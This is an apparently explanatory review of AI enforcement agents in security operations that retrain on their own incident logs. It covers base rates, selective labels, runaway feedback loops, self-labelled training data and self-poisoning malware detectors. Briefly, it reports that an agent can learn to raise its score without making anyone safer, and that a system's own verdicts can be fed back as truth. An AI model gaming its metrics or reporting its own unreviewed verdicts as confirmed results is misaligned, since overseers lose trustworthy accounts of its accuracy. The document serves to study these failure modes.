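# Retraining AI enforcement agents on their own incident logs: drift, false positives and reward hacking in security operations

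## What an enforcement agent does and how its log becomes training data

An enforcement agent is an AI system that acts on security events. It may dismiss an event as harmless, escalate it to a person, block something, isolate a machine or suspend an account. Many such systems work for a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks. Detection software sends these teams far more alerts than they can read carefully. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) put the load at tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction correspond to confirmed break-ins. Vendors now sell agents that read the alerts first, and many of these run on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

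The agent's decisions go into an incident log, which records events, what the agent did about them, and what anyone later concluded. The log is also a convenient source of examples for improving the agent, since it already holds thousands of worked cases from the organisation the agent protects. Retraining, in the broad sense, is any update of the agent from its log. But much of the log consists of the agent's own verdicts. If nobody corrects a wrong verdict, it can look exactly like a right one in the log, and the next version of the agent may learn from it.

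### From reading alerts to policing other software

In triage, the agent takes one alert, searches the surrounding records for evidence, and either closes the alert or passes it to an analyst. Other enforcement agents might act without passing the case to an analyst, for example by stopping a card payment, locking an account after a strange login, or disconnecting a laptop from the network because a program on it behaves like ransomware. A mistaken escalation wastes some of an analyst's time, while customers or colleagues lose access to their accounts if an agent suspends them by mistake.

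Some systems fall in between and advise analysts. In *Policy-Guided Threat Hunting*, Sahay, Eapen and colleagues (2026) built one that helps them decide whether to block, allow or monitor network traffic. A reinforcement learning component, which learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, screens the traffic first. A language model then examines only the traffic with a high priority score.

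An enforcement agent can also police other software agents. Tamang and Bora (2025), in *Enforcement Agents*, tested this in a simulation of six drones guarding a zone on a flat map. One drone in each run was malicious, meaning it did nothing when an enemy came near. The enforcement agent looked for drones that failed to react to a nearby enemy and switched them back to normal behaviour. Tamang and Bora ran the simulation 30 times each with zero, one and two enforcement agents, and they report success rates of 0%, 7.4% and 26.7%. The 7.4% figure does not match their run-by-run table, which lists one success in 30 runs, or 3.3%. They wrote the detection rule by hand and left learning to future work.

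### The loop, step by step

Suppose an employee reports an email as suspicious. The mail system raises an alert for this event. The agent examines the sender, text and links, then decides whether to close or escalate the alert. It stores a record of the verdict, often with the evidence and a reason.

If the agent escalated the alert, an analyst investigates and either confirms the threat or marks the alert as a false alarm. If the agent closed it, the agent's verdict may stand without further review, as Tsegai and colleagues point out. Either way, the log now holds a disposition, the final verdict for that alert. Unless someone has recorded who reached that verdict, whoever later exports the log as data can't tell whether an analyst checked it.

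The operator then retrains the agent on the dispositions in the log. The operator usually also computes a score from the same log, such as the share of escalations that analysts confirmed or the average time per alert, and uses it to judge the new version. In some designs, the training procedure adjusts the agent directly to raise the score. The updated agent then handles the next day's emails, and its decisions become the next day's log. Mistakes by the agent and its reviewers carry forward through the labels. The agent can also learn to raise the score without making anyone safer.

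Retraining can change an agent in three places. One is the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025), a paper on triage by teams of language-model agents, describes a system called AACT that learns from the record of analysts' past decisions. It imitates those decisions to close harmless alerts automatically and escalate critical ones. The reinforcement-learning component that Sahay and colleagues built also stores what it learns in weights.

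Lessons from the log can also go into written rules, which are instructions in code or plain language, such as "close failed-login alerts from the test server". Microsoft Defender, for example, lets customers write tuning rules that resolve chosen alerts automatically. People usually write such rules, but REFINE, a language-model system, rewrites its own from past cases.

An agent with stored memory can leave its weights and rules unchanged and instead keep notes on earlier cases, which it looks up when a similar case arrives. Mistakes in rules and memory are easier to reverse than mistakes in weights, provided somebody notices them, because a person can read a rule or a note and delete it. A change to weights is spread over many numbers, so removing one bad lesson usually means going back to an earlier copy of the model and training it again.

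### Why most alarms are false

A false positive is a harmless event that the agent treats as a threat. A false negative is a real threat that the agent lets through. Precision is the share of flagged events that are real threats, and recall is the share of real threats that the agent flags. The base rate is the share of all events that are real threats.

An agent might see 10,000 alerts a day, of which 20 are real threats, a base rate of 0.2%. It might escalate 18 of those threats and about 100 (1%) of the 9,980 harmless alerts.

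| | Escalated | Closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless alerts | about 100 | about 9,880 | 9,980 |
| All alerts | about 118 | about 9,882 | 10,000 |

Recall is 18/20, or 90%. Precision is 18/118, or about 15%. This agent catches nine threats in ten and errs on only one harmless alert in a hundred, and still about 85 of every 100 escalations are false alarms. One per cent of a very large group outnumbers ninety per cent of a tiny one. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of harmless alerts that the agent escalates, then

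$$\text{precision} = \frac{b \cdot r}{b \cdot r + (1-b) \cdot f} = \frac{0.0018}{0.0018 + 0.00998} \approx 0.15$$

The second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so even perfect recall would raise precision only to about 17%. For half of the escalations to be real, *f* would have to fall from 1% to about 0.18%, or 18 false alarms a day.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied this reasoning to computer security. The base-rate fallacy is the common habit of ignoring the base rate when judging what a positive test means. Axelsson imagined a modest installation with a couple of dozen users that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records, so only 20 records in a million belong to an attack. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm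 rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at the same false-alarm rate, the share of real alarms drops only to 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even with perfect detection. Axelsson assumed these traffic figures rather than measuring them, and a modern company's would differ, but the argument holds as long as attacks are rare among ordinary events. He also expected that a security officer who faces mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all of them.

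The same arithmetic makes the closed alerts look good even when the agent misses most threats. In the running example, 9,880 of the 9,882 closed alerts are harmless, or 99.98%. If the agent had missed 15 of the 20 threats, about 99.85% of its closed alerts would still be harmless. An agent that closed every alert would be right on 99.8% of them, compared with 99% for the agent in the example, so overall accuracy is close to useless as a score here. Anyone who samples the closed alerts for training data will find almost no errors, but the few that exist are the missed attacks.

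### A learning agent on the market

Some products already contain loops of this kind. In March 2025 Microsoft announced six security agents that it said "learn from feedback" (Microsoft, 2025). One of them, the Phishing Triage Agent, handles emails that employees report as suspicious. Microsoft now calls it the Security Alert Triage Agent and has extended it, in preview, to some alerts about cloud services and user identities. When an alert arrives, the agent investigates it by itself. If it finds a false alarm, it labels the alert a false positive and closes it. If it finds a threat, it leaves the incident open for an analyst.

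Microsoft's documentation describes an agent that learns through stored memory. An analyst who disagrees with a verdict changes the classification and writes a reason in plain language. By default, that text goes into an audit record and the agent does not learn from it. If the analyst ticks a box, the system turns the comment into a "lesson", shows a preview, and checks that the lesson is relevant and does not conflict with earlier feedback. Once the analyst saves the lesson, the agent treats it as supporting evidence in similar cases. An administrator can later reject it. Analysts can give feedback only once per alert, and only on email and collaboration alerts.

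Some of Microsoft's other descriptions of the agent claim more. Its guide to the agent under the older name says that the agent "continuously improves its decision-making", and the product listing claims continuous gains in accuracy. On its community site, Microsoft describes a "continuous feedback loop" that "fine-tunes the agent's behavior" and reduces the need for manual verification. Fine-tuning normally means changing a model's weights, whereas the documented mechanism adds notes to a memory. The approval step also keeps the agent's own unreviewed verdicts from becoming lessons automatically, which removes the crudest form of the danger. It protects less against a mistaken analyst. A conflict check can catch a lesson that contradicts an earlier one, but it would pass two wrong lessons that agree.

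The agent's performance page shows daily activity, mean time to triage and the computing capacity used. These figures are useful for planning and budgeting, but none measures whether the verdicts were right.

The best evidence on the agent's accuracy comes from Microsoft. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) randomly assigned 167 external security analysts to three groups and gave each analyst a queue of 25 emails to classify. One group worked unaided. Another saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had flagged as malicious placed first. The third saw the emails in the same order but did not know an agent was involved. The emails came from a pool of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of which were malicious.

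The agent made no errors on those 93 emails. Bono estimated that if analysts read only the emails the agent flags and the agent closes the rest, they find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as unaided analysts do. The estimate falls to 3.1 times under harsher assumptions, with 20% of emails malicious and the agent at 80% precision and recall, which is close to what Microsoft measures internally on large samples. Most of the gain came from not reading the emails the agent cleared. The trial found no statistically significant difference in recall between the assisted and unaided workflows at that 80% level.

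The pool contained no errors, so Bono planted some to see how analysts would respond. He took malicious emails, changed the agent's verdict to harmless and attached a plausible reason. Analysts who saw the false verdict missed 46% of these emails, against 17% in the unaided group. Each analyst saw only one such email, so the percentages are based on about fifty people per group, but the gap is large and statistically significant. Bono takes it as a reason to close emails the agent has cleared without having analysts read them, because analysts tend to agree with the agent anyway. The finding is more worrying for an agent that learns from its reviewers, because reviewers who have already seen its verdict are a poor source of independent labels, and the errors they overlook are missed attacks.

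The analysts' deference to the agent did not extend to emails it called malicious. They missed 54% of the planted false positives, compared with 48% for the unaided group, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The trial measured the agent at only one point in time and did not test whether it learns from feedback. Microsoft's documentation gives no accuracy figures from before and after a customer begins to add lessons. Microsoft, which makes the agent, has some experimental evidence that it triages phishing well, but has only asserted that it improves with feedback.

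### What the benchmarks measure

Language-model triage has had more mixed results in academic tests. Tsegai and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH by replaying recorded activity from a simulated company through a working alert system. An agent receives one alert, decides what to search for, and then closes or escalates it. The main test has 1,247 alerts from a single four-day scenario, 225 of them from attacks. Agents using five common ways of organising a language model's reasoning missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts.

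The transcripts give some idea why. When an agent's searches found nothing, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, as though one empty search meant there was no attack. One approach had the model criticise its own verdict, which corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong. The model reviewed one alert at a time and was not retrained, but the result is a bad sign for any scheme in which an agent checks its own past work.

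Tsegai and colleagues then designed AIDA, a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it, and a judge decides. The judge requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attacks and had a precision of 94.8%. In a second scenario of 337 alerts, about 20 of them attacks, it missed one attack.

These results are impressive, but they come from narrow material. Of the 225 attack alerts in the main test, 220 came from two kinds of scanning. The main comparison used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and newer models may do better or worse with the same procedure. When Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA on five openly available models, using 300 alerts, F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall, where 1 is best) ranged from 0.098 to 0.952. The base rate matters even more. Attacks make up 18% of the main test set, ninety times the share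 in the running example. AIDA escalated about 1.2% of the harmless alerts, much like the agent in the example. If it kept the same error rates on 10,000 alerts a day with 20 real threats, it would raise about 117 false alarms a day, and its precision would fall from 95% to about 14%.

Wei and colleagues, several of whom work for the security company Fluency Security, tested CORTEX, which splits the work among specialised agents, on records of real investigations from a dataset of "several thousand". Its false-positive rate was 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same search tools and 29.8% for one without tools. They say they compute this rate on "non-actionable predictions", which would ordinarily mean missed threats, so the figure is hard to compare with the 1% in the running example. CORTEX was also slower, taking a median of about two and a half minutes per alert, compared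 with 45 seconds for the single agent with tools.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of work with fewer cases. Its benchmark, SIABENCH, has 135 alert-triage scenarios and 25 longer investigations with 229 questions between them. The investigations come from public training platforms for junior analysts, so the researchers reworded the scenarios and renamed files to make it harder for a model to recite a published solution. They tested 11 models and found that recent ones such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 did significantly better than older ones, especially on complex tasks, but still had much room for improvement.

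All three benchmarks test how well an agent decides, but none is designed to test what happens when it learns from its decisions. Wei and colleagues list learning from analyst feedback as future work, and they prevented CORTEX from carrying information between alerts so that one case could not influence another. That is sensible for a fair test of triage, but a deployed agent with a memory is meant to carry information between alerts, and the mistakes in its earlier verdicts carry over too.

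## What the log leaves out, and how attention concentrates where the agent already looks

An agent can learn from a mistake only if someone finds it. Analysts check the alerts an agent escalates but often not the ones it closes, so the log records the agent's false positives much better than the attacks it let through.

### Outcomes that depend on earlier decisions

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which cases have a known outcome. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant would return for the hearing only if the judge releases that person before trial. Because judges choose whom to release, the released defendants aren't a random sample, and a program that does well on their records may do badly on other defendants.

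In alert triage, the label comes from the more severe decision, escalation. Blocking is more like denying bail. If an agent stops a program from running or refuses a login, no one sees whether allowing it would have caused harm. Dennis Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, writes that models in such settings are usually updated only on accepted cases, and warns that the missing cases may lead to worse decisions. An agent that both triages and blocks therefore learns little about the alerts it found least suspicious or the actions it found most suspicious.

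*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) formalizes what goes wrong in training. Let *Y* = 1 if an alert is a real threat, let *D* = 1 if someone examined it, and let *X* be everything the log records about it. The operator wants to know P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the chance that an alert with these features is a threat. A model trained only on examined alerts instead estimates P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1), the chance that such an alert is a threat given that it looked bad enough to examine. In the running example of 10,000 alerts a day, 15% of the examined alerts are threats, compared with 0.2% of all alerts.

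The standard correction is to weight each examined case by the inverse of its chance of being examined. If alerts of some kind had a one-in-ten chance of reaching an analyst, each one that did counts ten times. This works only if every kind of alert has some chance of being examined, a condition statisticians call positivity. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that selective labels usually violate this condition, because the cases that look easiest to dismiss never receive a label. A software agent with a fixed threshold violates it for every alert below the threshold. Those alerts have no chance of escalation, so there are no examined cases to weight.

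Software agents are easier to correct than judges in one respect, because an operator can record everything an agent saw. A judge may react to something in the courtroom that never reaches the court's database, and this hidden information spoils many statistical corrections. However, the missing outcomes are still missing even when the record of an agent's inputs is complete.

The same gap affects scoring if the operator estimates recall from the log alone. The agent in the running example found 18 of 20 threats, but the log records the two it missed as harmless, so its recall looks like 18 out of 18. A worse version that found only nine threats would also seem to have perfect recall. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, discuss lenders who train and test credit models only on the loans they granted, and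 warn that testing on the wrong population can be highly misleading. D'Amour (2025), in the commentary *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes how the data for judging a new decision system come from the system it is meant to improve.

Several methods recover part of the missing information, mostly by using disagreement among decision-makers. Lakkaraju and colleagues' contraction method compares a model with human decision-makers by using the differences between them. If some judges release people whom others would jail, the lenient judges' records contain outcomes that the strict judges' records lack. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) shows when such differences are enough to determine a model's error exactly, and gives upper and lower bounds for when they aren't. A security team with several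 analysts might use these methods, but a single agent that handles every alert by the same rule doesn't produce the disagreement they need.

De-Arteaga and colleagues took the opposite approach and used agreement among staff at a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, who decide which calls to investigate. If staff would almost never investigate a kind of call, the researchers labeled it a true negative in the training data. This barely changed the model's measured accuracy on the real data, probably because staff would dismiss few calls that reliably. The researchers then altered the data so that staff confidently dismissed many more calls. On the altered data, a model trained only on investigated calls did badly on the dismissed ones, and tests on investigated calls alone didn't reveal this weakness.

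The method assumes that when experts agree, they are probably right. That may be reasonable for experienced staff who judge separately, but it is a poor assumption for an enforcement agent. The agent's decisions are consistent because the same software made all of them, and a systematic blind spot could make them as consistent as expertise would.

Hospital records often list untested patients as healthy. An incident log that marks every closed alert as harmless has the same problem. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) presents a method that replaces these assumed negatives with estimated probabilities. The method reduced bias in simulations and in a test on partly simulated sepsis data, but it cannot learn anything about patients who had no chance of being tested.

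### Learning from the alerts that investigators check

Card fraud detection is the closest well-studied problem to alert triage. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) based their work on an industrial partner's system and tested it on more than 75 million online payments. About 0.2% of the payments were fraudulent, the same base rate as in the running example.

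Fixed rules first deny the payments that are plainly fraudulent. A model then scores the payments that went through, and investigators call the holders of the most suspicious cards. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day. The model gets its labels in three ways. Investigators' verdicts arrive within a day, and cardholders' disputes often arrive weeks after the charge. Every other payment counts as genuine once enough time has passed without a complaint. Denied payments never enter this process, so the model can't learn whether the blocking rules were right.

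The researchers compared a model trained only on cards that investigators had checked with one trained on all payments from a slightly earlier period. On their 2014–2015 data, 73% of the payments flagged by the first model were fraudulent, compared with 57% for the second. But the first model was worse at ranking payments in general. Given one fraudulent and one genuine payment at random, it scored the fraudulent one higher 87% of the time, compared with 94% for the second. An operator who judged the models only by the precision of their alerts would therefore choose the one that was worse at separating fraudulent from genuine payments overall.

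Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also tested an idealised model that received the correct label for every recent payment, which no real system could have. It ranked payments best, at 96%, but only 63% of its alerts were fraud, making it less precise than the model trained on checked cards. That model had learned from the checked cards to separate fraud from payments that merely look like fraud, which is most of what an investigator needs. The best practical result came from training two models separately, one on each kind of data, and averaging their scores. This raised precision to 77% and kept the ranking score at 94%.

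They also tried the standard correction, which weights each checked payment by the inverse of its chance of selection. Precision fell from 73% to 68% on one dataset and from 73% to 59% on another, although the weighted version also used a different kind of decision tree, which may explain part of the drop. The researchers blame the way the system selects cards. The model picks payments that look fraudulent, so the weights reduce the influence of the most informative examples of fraud. When they instead drew training payments at random from those above €500, the correction worked.

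Checking a random sample of unflagged payments would fill the gap in the log directly, but Dal Pozzolo and colleagues write that investigators would ignore such requests. Checking payments that are probably genuine takes time away from suspicious ones. The same objection applies to any plan to estimate missed attacks by random audit.

Fraud detection has one advantage that many security teams lack. Cardholders read their statements, and some report frauds that the model missed. Victims of a stolen password or a quiet server intrusion receive no comparable statement that would reveal it.

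### A runaway loop with two network segments

The fraud model chose which payments people examined, whereas police forces have to divide their patrols between places. Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols, and police then add what they find to those records. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) simulated this for drug crime in Oakland, California, using PredPol's published algorithm. They compared its choices with estimates of where drug users lived, and the algorithm kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods. The Markup (2021) notes that the simulation did not use the company's actual predictions, and that predictive policing companies had not released their raw data.

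HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* defends the result against critics who doubt the group's estimates of drug use. It argues that even if the police began with representative data, using the algorithm would make the data unrepresentative. PredPol has told its own critics that the algorithm uses no data on race, but that doesn't answer this argument, because the feedback loop can arise from counts of past incidents alone.

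*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains why this happens. Its model has one police officer and two neighbourhoods, but the same mathematics fits an agent that can investigate only one of two network segments, A or B, at a time. An imaginary urn holds a ball for each past incident, marked with the segment where it occurred. The agent draws a ball at random, investigates the segment marked on it, and returns the ball. If it finds a threat, it also adds another ball with the same mark. The proportion of A balls is therefore both the agent's estimate of A's share of the threats and the share of its attention that A receives.

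All the incidents in this version are discovered incidents, meaning the agent found them by looking. Ensign and colleagues want each segment to receive attention in proportion to its threats. If checks find a threat 10% of the time in segment A and 11% of the time in segment B, A should receive 10/21 of the attention, or 47.6%.

Even when the threat rates are equal, the long-run share of A balls can settle far from one-half. It follows a beta distribution, a standard probability curve whose shape here depends only on the starting counts. With one ball of each kind at the start, every final split is equally likely. With 600 A balls and 300 B balls, the share will almost certainly settle close to two-thirds, although the segments are equally dangerous. A long history makes the split more stable but no more accurate. If the agent ignored the log and chose a segment by a fair coin toss each time,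 its counts would converge on the true ratio of threats.

When the rates differ, the outcome is no longer random. Let *x* be the share of A balls. Given that the next check or some later one adds a ball, the chance that this ball is an A is

$$\frac{0.10\,x}{0.10\,x + 0.11\,(1-x)}$$

At an even split, the formula gives 47.6%, the correct share for segment A. As those entries accumulate, *x* falls below one half and the agent looks at A less often. Once *x* reaches 47.6%, only 45.2% of new entries come from A. The formula's result is always smaller than *x*, so the share keeps falling past the correct value. In the long run, the agent gives all its attention to segment B, even though B is only one percentage point more dangerous.

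How alarming the theorem is depends partly on how long that long run takes, and it can be very long. In this urn, the number of A balls grows roughly as the 10/11 power of the number of B balls. Starting from 50 of each, the agent would need about 1.4 million checks before A's share fell to one-third. An officer on one patrol a day would take almost 4,000 years. An agent that made 10,000 checks a day would take about five months, or about 40 years if threats were a hundred times rarer in both segments. A's share falls faster when the threat rates are further apart. With rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, the same agent would cut segment A's share to 11%, a third of the correct figure, in a little over six months. Dropping old records from the log speeds up the shift further, because each new finding then carries more weight.

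One could also defend the runaway, because segment B yields more threats per check and sending every check there maximises the number of threats found. With the correct split, 10.5% of checks find a threat, and after the runaway 11% do, so the operator would see a small improvement. Ensign and colleagues justify proportional attention with a case in which there are just enough officers to stop all crime, but few police forces or security teams have that capacity. A stronger reason for proportional attention in security is that an attacker can benefit from a segment nobody checks.

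### Adding incidents that users report

Real logs also contain reported incidents, which come from users or outsiders whether or not the agent was looking. An employee might forward a suspicious email, or another company might warn that it is receiving malicious traffic. Reports from both segments enter the log at every step, while discovered incidents come only from the segment the agent chose.

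Ensign and colleagues give discovered incidents a weight *w<sub>d</sub>* and reported incidents a weight *w<sub>r</sub>*, with the two adding up to 1. Let *d<sub>A</sub>* and *d<sub>B</sub>* be the rates at which the agent discovers threats when it looks in each segment, and *r<sub>A</sub>* and *r<sub>B</sub>* the rates at which people report them. Three abbreviations keep the result short. Write *u* for *w<sub>r</sub>* times *r<sub>A</sub>* and *v* for *w<sub>r</sub>* times *r<sub>B</sub>*, the weighted reports from each segment. Write *g* for *w<sub>d</sub>* times the amount by which *d<sub>B</sub>* exceeds *d<sub>A</sub>*, the weighted gap in discoveries. If *g* is greater than zero, segment A's long-run share of attention is

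$$x^* = \frac{s - \sqrt{s^2 - 4gu}}{2g}, \qquad s = g + u + v$$

Suppose that people report threats at the true rates, so *r<sub>A</sub>* and *d<sub>A</sub>* are both 10%, and *r<sub>B</sub>* and *d<sub>B</sub>* are both 11%. With equal weights, *g* is 0.005, *u* is 0.05 and *v* is 0.055, so *s* is 0.11 and *x\** comes to 46.4%. Other weights give these results:

| Weight on discovered incidents | Segment A's long-run share |
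|---|---|
| 0 (reports only) | 47.6%, the correct share |
| 0.5 | 46.4% |
| 0.9 | 37.6% |
| 0.99 | 9.0% |
| 1 (discoveries only) | 0% |

Honest reports greatly reduce the error. With equal weights, it is just over one percentage point, but it grows as the segments' rates diverge. At rates of 10% and 20%, equal weighting gives segment A 26.8% instead of the correct third. A log made up almost entirely of the agent's own detections falls near the bottom of the table, where small changes in the weight have large effects.

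The brake depends on people reporting equally well everywhere. Suppose segment B consists of servers that nobody uses directly, so its threats go unreported, while the staff in segment A report theirs at the true rate. If the discovery rates stay at 10% and 11% and the weights are equal, segment A ends up with all the attention instead, even though segment B is more dangerous. This happens because staff reports add A balls at every step, while nothing adds a B ball unless the agent looks there.

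### The Oakland simulation and the repair

Ensign and colleagues tested the urn on Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. They used the incident counts from the two areas with the most recorded incidents, 609 and 379, as the starting numbers of balls. Based on estimated drug use, the true rates were 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, so the busiest area should have received 56.7% of the patrols. They ran the simulation 1,000 times over 1,000 days, and each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day to imitate a system that gradually forgets. When they used only discovered incidents, the urn converged to sending 100% of the patrols to the busiest area. Adding reported incidents with equal weight reduced the error, but the urn still settled on the wrong share.

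A second test compared the busiest area with a randomly chosen one that had only seven recorded incidents. The busiest area had 87 times as many recorded incidents, but its estimated rate was only about 1.6 times as high. Its correct share was 61%, but the uncorrected urn again went to 100%.

The repair changes which discoveries enter the training data. After each discovery, the agent draws a second ball and records the discovery only if that ball has the other segment's mark. It therefore records a smaller share of what it finds in the segment it checks more often. Suppose it sends 900 of 1,000 checks to segment A and 100 to segment B. At the usual rates of 10% and 11%, it finds 90 threats in A and 11 in B. It keeps a tenth of the A findings and nine-tenths of the B findings, which leaves 9 and 9.9 on average, the correct ratio of 10 to 11. The agent can still respond to all 101 threats,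 because the filter affects only its training data.

With this filter, the Oakland urns appeared to converge to the correct shares. Ensign and colleagues also applied it to PredPol's published algorithm without changing the algorithm. They simulated 300 separate years, with the software retraining each day on the previous 180 days of incidents. The software's allocations fluctuated wildly and didn't settle on the correct shares until the filter was added, after which they moved around those shares but remained noisy. When a log mixes discovered and reported incidents, the researchers filter only the discovered ones and give full weight to reports from the place where nobody was sent.

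When threats are rare, the filter leaves few findings to train on. In the example above, it discards about four in five. An operator could instead keep every finding and weight it by the inverse of the share of checks sent to its segment. Each finding from segment B would then count ten times, including any that are mistaken.

This is the same inverse weighting that failed in the fraud experiments, but the settings differ. The urn gives each segment a known chance of a check, and the aim is only to learn how common threats are in each segment. The fraud model sent only the top-ranked payments to investigators, so most payments had no real chance of a check, and the aim was to produce precise alerts. An agent that ranks alerts and escalates the worst resembles the fraud model. To use the repair, its operator would have to make selection partly random and record the probabilities.

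### Where a security log differs from the urn

The urn model uses only a count for each place. Most enforcement agents use far more information. What an agent learns from an attack in segment B may help it recognise the same attack in segment A, which could weaken the feedback loop. But it could also spread an error across segments if the agent wrongly learns that a kind of event is harmless everywhere. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out richer predictors, and they tested it on policing data, not network logs.

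The model also assumes that one must choose between places, but a security team can run sensors on every segment at once, and software can give every alert at least a quick look. Deep investigation and analysts' time are scarce, so the loop should be weaker where the agent has the capacity to investigate everything. Even then, the agent receives only what the detection software flags. If the operator uses the log to decide which detection rules to keep, the same loop can start earlier, at the detection stage.

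Threat rates may not stay fixed, as the model assumes, because attackers have a strong incentive to move to the segment with fewer checks. The assumption of honest reporting is also doubtful. Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that crime reporting varies by area and type of crime, and they warn that their repair may stop working if this assumption fails. Security reporting probably varies more, because a user can notice ransomware immediately but never notice a stolen password.

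In the urn model, every ball stands for a real threat. In practice, an enforcement agent often raises more false alarms than true ones, and if someone records a false alarm as a confirmed attack, that also adds a ball. A segment full of unusual but harmless software could then draw more and more of the agent's attention even if it is never attacked.

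## How false labels teach the agent to repeat its errors

A wrong label trains the agent to repeat a mistake, whereas a missing label only deprives it of an example. Wrong labels can enter an incident log when the system stores the agent's own verdict as the truth, when an analyst approves a mistaken verdict because the agent suggested it, or when two analysts judge the same kind of alert differently. Labels also come from other security products, whose makers may have copied them from one another.

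### Blocked customers recorded as fraudsters

Nobody learns whether a block was right, but the operator still needs a label for the case, and the easiest one to record is the agent's own verdict. In *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) studied how this affects models that screen bank account applications. They write that it is common practice to reuse a model's rejections as examples of fraud when training later models.

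They simulated the practice with more than 500,000 real applications that a large retail bank received over eight months. About 1% were fraudulent. They trained the first model on three months of correctly labeled applications, used the next month to set its threshold, and tested it on the month after that. They repeated this with a new model, moving forward one month each time, for four rounds in all. From the second round on, every application that an earlier model had rejected counted as fraud, even if it was legitimate. So did the frauds that earlier models had let through, on the assumption that these eventually come to light.

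In each round, Pombal and colleagues set the threshold so that the model would reject 5% of the honest applications in the middle month, a limit that banks usually require. But some of that month's labels were also false. An honest applicant whom an earlier model had rejected was labeled a fraudster, so rejecting that person again counted as correct. The bank would have believed its false-positive rate was 5%, while the real rate roughly tripled over the four rounds. Among older applicants, it rose from 8% to 30%.

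The damage came so quickly partly because fraud is rare. Out of 10,000 applications, about 100 are fraudulent. A model that rejects 5% of the 9,900 honest ones turns away 495 real customers. If the bank labels them as fraudsters alongside the 100 real ones, 83% of the new fraud examples are honest people. Correctly labeled data from the early months dilutes these examples at first, but it makes up a smaller share of the training data with every round.

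Pombal and colleagues tried setting a separate threshold for each age group, so that honest people in both would face the same risk of rejection, but the gap between the groups still tended to widen as false labels accumulated. Dropping older training data seemed to bring the believed and real error rates closer together, but it made the groups' treatment more unequal. The closer match between error rates is odd, since the oldest months had the cleanest labels, and the researchers don't explain it.

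The experiment used one dataset and ran for only four rounds. Ordinary changes in the applications account for a little of the gap between the believed and real rates, since the two already differed slightly before any false labels entered. The experiment also assumes that missed frauds come to light, which is more favorable than most security teams can expect. Even so, it shows how a false-positive rate can look steady on the operator's dashboard while it is actually rising.

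### Malware detectors that train on their own guesses

Some systems store their own verdicts as labels by design. Labeling malware takes skilled people or slow automated analysis, so researchers have tried letting detectors label new programs themselves. They call these guesses pseudo-labels and the practice self-training. *DroidEvolver*, an early example, detected Android malware. It combined the weighted votes of five simple models into a label for each app, then used those labels to update itself without human involvement. Its developers tested it on 33,294 harmless apps and 34,722 malicious ones.

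In *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*, Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021) retested DroidEvolver after removing sources of bias from the original test. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) describes one of these biases as an unrealistic ratio of harmless apps to malware. In the new test, DroidEvolver's performance soon began to fall. Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues traced the fall to flaws in how the model made and used its pseudo-labels, and wrote that it "poisons itself".

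When malicious apps are rarer, a detector that retrains on its own labels learns from far worse ones, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose it catches 95% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps. If half of all apps are malicious, as in the original test, about 5% of the apps it labels as malware are harmless. If only a tenth are malicious, that share rises to 32%.

Kan and colleagues built a more robust version, DroidEvolver++, but Alam and colleagues say it still deteriorates quickly when it learns only from pseudo-labels. *MORPH* (2024) compared DroidEvolver++ with a copy that received no updates. Both did poorly as malware changed, and the updates lowered the F1 score by a further 2.65%.

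Kan and colleagues still regard pseudo-labels as promising if designers take great care, and a toy example from Alam and colleagues supports this view. In it, two groups of points slowly rotate around a centre. A classifier that never updates misclassifies most of them by the end, while one that retrains on its own guesses at every step keeps up with the rotation. Self-training can work when the data change slowly enough for most of the guesses to stay right.

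Their own method, ADAPT, guards against this by using only confident guesses and adjusting the model so that its confidence scores better match how often it is right. Every month, it combines new guesses with the original labeled data and retrains its tree-based models from scratch, so an old mistake is less likely to become permanent. ADAPT beat competing methods on five malware datasets. *LFreeDA* (2025), a method for Windows malware, avoids repeated self-training because of the risk of self-poisoning. In the MORPH experiments, the damage also shrank when experts labeled a few selected cases.

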